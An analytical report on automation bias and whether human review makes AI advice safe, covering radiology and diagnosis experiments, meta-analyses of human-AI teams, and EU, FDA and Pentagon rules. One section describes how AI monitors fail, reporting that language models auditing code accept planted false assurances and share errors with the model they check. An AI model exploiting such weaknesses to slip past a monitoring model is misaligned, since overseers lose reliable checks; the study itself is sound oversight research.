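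Medical explanations are harder to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and images. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats, including the errors GPT-4 had made.

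| Format of the advice | AI's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI when its diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30% |

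(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice the AI's errors. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists followed wrong step-by-step advice much less often than wrong advice at the top of a list, but about as often as a wrong diagnosis with hardly any explanation. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped them notice few errors that they would have missed with a bare diagnosis.

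Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in one more case when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a bare diagnosis, which could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point difference between those two groups. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when they looked only at cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. They note that this excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. The rates in the last column also come from only four to seven cases per format, so one persuasive error could change them considerably.

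The poor result for lists is surprising, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. This can't be the full explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list.

People can score higher on "appropriate reliance" without getting better at judging advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested two additions to an AI's overall recommendation: explanations, and separate advice based on each type of data the AI had used. People followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of trials when they saw only the overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when they also saw both additions. But with the additions, they were more likely to follow the AI in general and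 no better at telling right advice from wrong.

The arithmetic is simple. If people become *x* points more likely to follow all advice, right or wrong, the share of appropriate responses changes by

*x* × (1 − 2*e*).

If a tool is wrong 25% of the time, people who follow it 10 percentage points more often will score 5 points higher, even if their judgement hasn't improved. If the tool were wrong 75% of the time on some difficult type of case, the same change would lower their score on those cases by 5 points. An average over easy and difficult cases could hide this loss.

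### Training, accountability and practice with failures

General training in AI has had disappointing results so far. Physicians who know that a chatbot can be wrong still have to work out which of its recommendations are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong advice misled physicians despite a 20-hour course, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The physicians in the later trial of confidence cues also had training, at least 10 hours under the registered plan. The cues still improved their scores, so the training had evidently left room for improvement.

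More specific instructions may work better. In the test with 144 students, explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors, while only telling students to verify had no significant effect. But those students could check the aid at a glance, whereas a lawyer would still have to find time to read the cases.

Holding people accountable is meant to give them more reason to check advice that they are already able to check. It made no significant difference to professional pilots in a study by Mosier and colleagues. But in an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Perhaps the pilots already felt responsible, so the added accountability had little effect. What people have to answer for probably matters too, since analysts who are held to account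 for late reports have a reason to check less.

Training can include wrong advice so that people experience an aid's failures directly. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice. The sample was small, but the result fits the 1993 experiment in which people using automation of varying reliability noticed far more of its failures.

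This is hard to apply to language models. An analyst who is shown ten invented citations may become good at noticing them but still miss a real report about the wrong ship. Practice cases would also have to cover misreadings and omissions, and would need updating when the model changed. They should include plenty of correct advice too, or the practice might produce the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

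### Effect, time and side effects

The experiments measured different outcomes in different people, so the effects in this table do not form a ranking.

| Measure | Main result | Added time | Effect on use of correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark figure and traffic light | Reasoning score 7.6 points higher | Probably seconds | Unclear from the overall score |
| Warning during a conversation | Followed 53.7% of steered recommendations instead of 71.7% | Probably seconds | Not tested |
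| Forcing functions in the meal experiment | Followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64% | 30 seconds in the version with a wait | Accuracy about 5 points lower (estimate) |
| Deciding before seeing the AI (Everett and colleagues) | No significant difference in overall score | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per case | Scored lower on diagnosis and next steps, with mostly good advice |
| Step-by-step explanation | 7.2 points higher than with a bare diagnosis | About half a minute of reading (estimate) | Followed at least as often |
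| Explaining the types of error | 2.59 commission errors out of six instead of 3.84 | One lesson | Unclear |
| Accountability | Helped students but not pilots | Time for extra checks | Unclear |
| Practice with failures | More checking | Extra training | Could lead to aversion |

In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who decided before seeing the AI's advice took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could have been chance. Without the six doctors who didn't follow the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds, which adds up to 46 minutes over a day of 30 cases. In the Chinese hospitals where consultations with a chatbot report averaged 3.1 minutes, an extra 92 seconds would lengthen each one by about half. A hospital would have to reserve the procedure for cases where an error would be serious, and someone would have to identify those cases in advance.

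None of the experiments in the table tested whether its effect lasts for months of ordinary work. The effect of warnings may fade, because computer security research reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues has found that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly. Varying a warning's appearance only slows the decline. The traffic light could be especially vulnerable because, under the registered rules, it turns green only when all three models are 100% confident. With a good tool, most cases might therefore be orange, and physicians could learn to ignore the colour. A hospital could test this by switching the light on for a random half of its physicians and comparing how often each group catches wrong advice in the first and sixth months.

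## Does human review make AI advice safe?

Hospitals, governments and armed forces often answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will make the final decision. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". For review to make AI advice safe, four premises have to hold, at least roughly:

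1. The reviewer can tell good advice from bad.
2. The reviewer has the time and the sources to check it.
3. The reviewer judges independently of the advice.
4. The reviewer can refuse the advice without penalty.

How well people tell good advice from bad depends on who they are and what they are judging. Lay readers of chatbots' explanations did only slightly better than chance in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. But residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation kept almost all of their accuracy when the AI's risk estimate was wrong. A specialist reviewing familiar work may well be able to recognize bad advice, but assigning someone to review advice doesn't ensure that they can.

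Even people with the skill to review AI advice often lack the time. One Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by the AI system Lavender. Finding what a summary omits can take as long as reading the whole file. AI may also reduce the time available. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) considers engineers who look for hazards in a new product, such as a robot that cares for elderly people at home. Managers who see an AI draft the analysis in minutes may give the engineers less time for their own. Siddique also estimates that engineers would spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the hazards the AI listed, leaving less for those it missed, such as how someone with dementia might react to the robot.

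### Two safeguards or one?

The error rates of a model and its human reviewer can be multiplied only if the reviewer is just as accurate when the model is wrong as when it is right. In that case, if the model is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer 18% of the time, both would be wrong in only 0.9% of cases.

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced mammogram readers gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. At 45.5% accuracy, a reviewer checking 500 wrong suggestions would leave 273 wrong ratings, about three times the 89 expected at 82.3% accuracy.

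This is an illustration, not a forecast. A reader with no suggestion might leave more than 89, because correct suggestions probably helped the readers reach 82.3%.

Withholding the AI's advice until reviewers have reached their own view is an obvious way to protect their independence. In Siddique's mathematical model, engineers who never see the AI's list while they work don't adopt its categories, spend time verifying it, or doubt a hazard because the AI didn't list it. The only harmful effect left is time pressure. This is an untested assumption of the model, and in the meal experiment cognitive forcing functions prevented only part of the damage from wrong advice.

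### Freedom to refuse

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and did not alert his superiors. Keating suggests that people who call for a "human in the loop" imagine someone like Petrov. Petrov was right, but he later received an official reprimand for mistakes in his logbook.

Experiments provide little evidence about penalties for refusing AI advice, because participants usually face none. They do show that being free to refuse is not enough to protect people from bad advice. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial could ignore the chatbot, but its errors still lowered their scores. At work, reviewers often have more to lose by refusing than by agreeing, because they may have to justify the decision, delay colleagues, and take the blame if the system was right.

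An organisation can look for this problem by comparing how often reviewers overrule a tool with how often the tool is wrong. If a random audit finds errors in 5% of recommendations and reviewers overrule 0.5% of all recommendations, they stop at most a tenth of the errors. The comparison would show that the review was failing, but not whether reviewers were afraid, rushed or unable to see the errors.

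### What if nobody reviewed the advice?

Defenders of human review argue, with good reason, that reviewers catch errors that would otherwise get through. In the example, the reader corrects 227 of the 500 wrong ratings and leaves 273, so review can be well worth having even if it stops under half of the errors. Officials also stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship after two earlier links in the chain had failed.

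This reply leaves out the correct advice that reviewers sometimes reject. Review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers correct more answers than they make wrong.

Suppose the reviewer corrects 45.5% of wrong answers, as in the example.

| Model's error rate | Wrong answers corrected, per 1,000 cases | Right answers the reviewer can spoil before review adds errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91 | 91 of 800 (11.4%) |
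| 5% | about 23 | about 23 of 950 (2.4%) |
| 1% | about 5 | about 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

Reviewers therefore need to be more disciplined as models improve. The table may even overstate how well review works, because people who rarely see errors may correct a smaller share of them.

Experiments that measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together can test whether review helps overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments, with 370 separate results. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is

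*g* = *J* × (average of the first group − average of the second) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

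| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but the pair usually does worse than the better of the two would do alone. This shortfall is larger in the second row, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 and −0.52 to −0.18), so the difference doesn't show that the problem has grown. The update is also evidence against the problem shrinking, although only 171 of its 1,955 results included the AI working alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the first analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which had given some reason to think the problem might be shrinking.

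These averages combine cases with opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, when people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = +0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments found both patterns, with the same design and the same AI accuracy in each case.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
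|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Human review cut the errors from 27 per 100 to 10 with the birds, but raised them from 27 to 31 with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. That fits the premise about telling good advice from bad, though they did not test it directly.

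The losses are limited evidence against human review, for two reasons. An organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better, so matching the better of the two is a hard standard. The pooled scores also don't weight errors by the harm they would do, so a reviewer who introduces ten harmless errors and prevents one mistaken armed boarding would be worth employing despite lowering the average score.

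### When the model is more accurate than its reviewer

In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians who used it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which people discounted correct advice from an AI.

Independent judgement alone does not make human review effective. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time. If the reviewer overrode the model whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall to 80%, and if they always deferred, the review would add nothing. To improve on the model, the reviewer has to recognise when to override it, and people who are worse at the task will often be worse at that too.

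There is an argument for removing the reviewer if a model has proved more accurate on the same kind of case and the reviewer sees only what the model saw, at least where errors are reversible. But in many of the decisions in this report, the reviewer could have checked evidence the model did not have. An analyst can go back to the manifest, a doctor can examine the patient again, and a targeting officer can ask for a new satellite image. A reviewer who is worse than the model at interpreting the file can then still catch an error in it. Most laboratory experiments are poor tests of this advantage, because they give the person and the AI the same material.

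A model can also be better on average but worse on some recognisable type of case. In the 2026 update, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had decided in advance who would do which part, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

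People may want a human decision-maker for reasons other than accuracy, for instance because a defendant should be able to argue with whoever decides the case. Such reasons can justify keeping a person in charge, but they don't show that the decision will be more accurate.

### How checks weaken inside an organisation

In the experiments, one person usually gets one piece of advice and knows that it came from an AI. In an organisation, readers may no longer know this once someone has copied the text into a standard document. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question where their data came from. With AI, she said, they can be more confident and have "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from".

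A Pentagon official told The Daily Beast that the department is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). But CNN's sources said there was no single set of rules for verifying AI output.

The Pentagon has been more specific about software. Its programmers have had to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" since 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used. A similar record attached to the intelligence report about the Chinese ship would have shown commanders that a chatbot had helped to write it. Analysts may have secret rules of this kind, but no public account of the case mentions any.

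Later reviewers may also assume that earlier ones did the checking. Suppose 500 wrong suggestions pass through three reviewers in turn, and each reviewer who checks corrects 45.5% of the errors that reach them. If all three check separately, about 81 errors remain (500 × 0.545³). If the second and third trust the first reviewer's signature instead of checking, about 273 remain, even though all three have signed the document. Even reviewers who check separately would probably leave more than 81, because experts tend to miss the same errors.

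Some organisations may try to avoid the weaknesses of human review by having a second model check the first. However, the second model can accept the first model's answer too readily or make the same errors.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured deference in language models that look for security flaws in computer code. They used 916 pairs of functions, each containing a flawed version and a repaired one. The models received the code along with notes from an analysis program. Some notes were true. Others were false, either listing a missing safety check as present or listing a check that the repair had added as missing. The models could tell which notes were true by reading the code.

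False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. After a warning, the models tended to look for the check and find it, but after an assurance they often didn't look. The pattern appeared across eleven model configurations from four companies, though its size varied. Liu and Gao also cite research in which a label such as "marked SAFE" from an earlier automated analysis shifted the verdicts of all eight models tested.

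The study covers only C and C++ code, so the 19-point figure doesn't apply to intelligence reports or medical notes. The direction of the effect is still a concern, because finished documents are full of assurances. A second model that reads "cargo confirmed against manifest" might accept the phrase without checking the manifest.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The instruction that worked best at first failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. A separate step worked better, in which the model checked each note against the code before a final audit that showed which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs with false assurances. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

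Shared errors are harder to remove, because they can occur even if the second model never sees the first one's answer. If two models each miss 5% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 0.25% of errors get past both. If the second model misses half of what the first misses, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many. The 2026 meta-analysis has this weakness too. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and an agent from a different model family checked a sample and mostly agreed. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that models from different families may make similar errors, and they checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

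### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical software, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons all let a person reject an AI's output. None of them appears to set a minimum time for review or protect someone who refuses the advice.

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide welfare claims or job applications. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of what the article calls automation bias.

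Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks matter because Skitka's pairs of students, who flew together, made about as many errors as students working alone. But EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border control and asylum agencies where it considers two checks disproportionate, and those agencies are among the most likely users.

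None of this binds developers yet. An amending law delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Critics doubt that awareness will achieve much. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people trust an accurate system more and so notice fewer of its failures. A more capable system may therefore be harder to supervise. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of automation bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases each person reviews in an hour. The experiments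 support the critics, since telling students to verify an aid's directions had no significant effect.

The US rules work differently, because the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) mainly concerns which software is regulated as a medical device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain the four conditions software must meet to avoid being classed as a device. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision rather than direct it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data and testing behind the software in plain language, and that the output include relevant facts about the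 patient and anything unknown.

The FDA ties the last condition to automation bias, which it expects to increase when a doctor has to act urgently. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore be exempt from device regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. The precaution is sensible, although studies disagree about whether time pressure increases reliance.

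Most published criticism is that the FDA is too strict or too vague. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes complaints that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no clear legal basis and held back innovation. The January 2026 version is looser. The FDA still prefers software that offers several options, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A commentary in the National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

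The preference for several options also has less support than one might expect. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis more often when it came first in a list of five than when it appeared alone, though only a few cases were involved. The FDA's condition is that a doctor can review the basis for the advice, but a doctor with three minutes per patient may never do so.

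American military policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, in practice this means commanders and operators must be able to understand the system, intervene and override it. The directive also requires realistic testing and legal review. It does not ban autonomous weapons, although a former Pentagon official writes in War on the Rocks that many people in the department believed the original version did.

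The main complaint is that "appropriate" has no clear definition. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would require human supervision, a manual fail-safe, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. These records would help investigators trace a mistake like the one in Minab. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep a person involved.

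President Trump ordered a revision of the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so it would not have covered the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, even though armed personnel were preparing to act on its answer.
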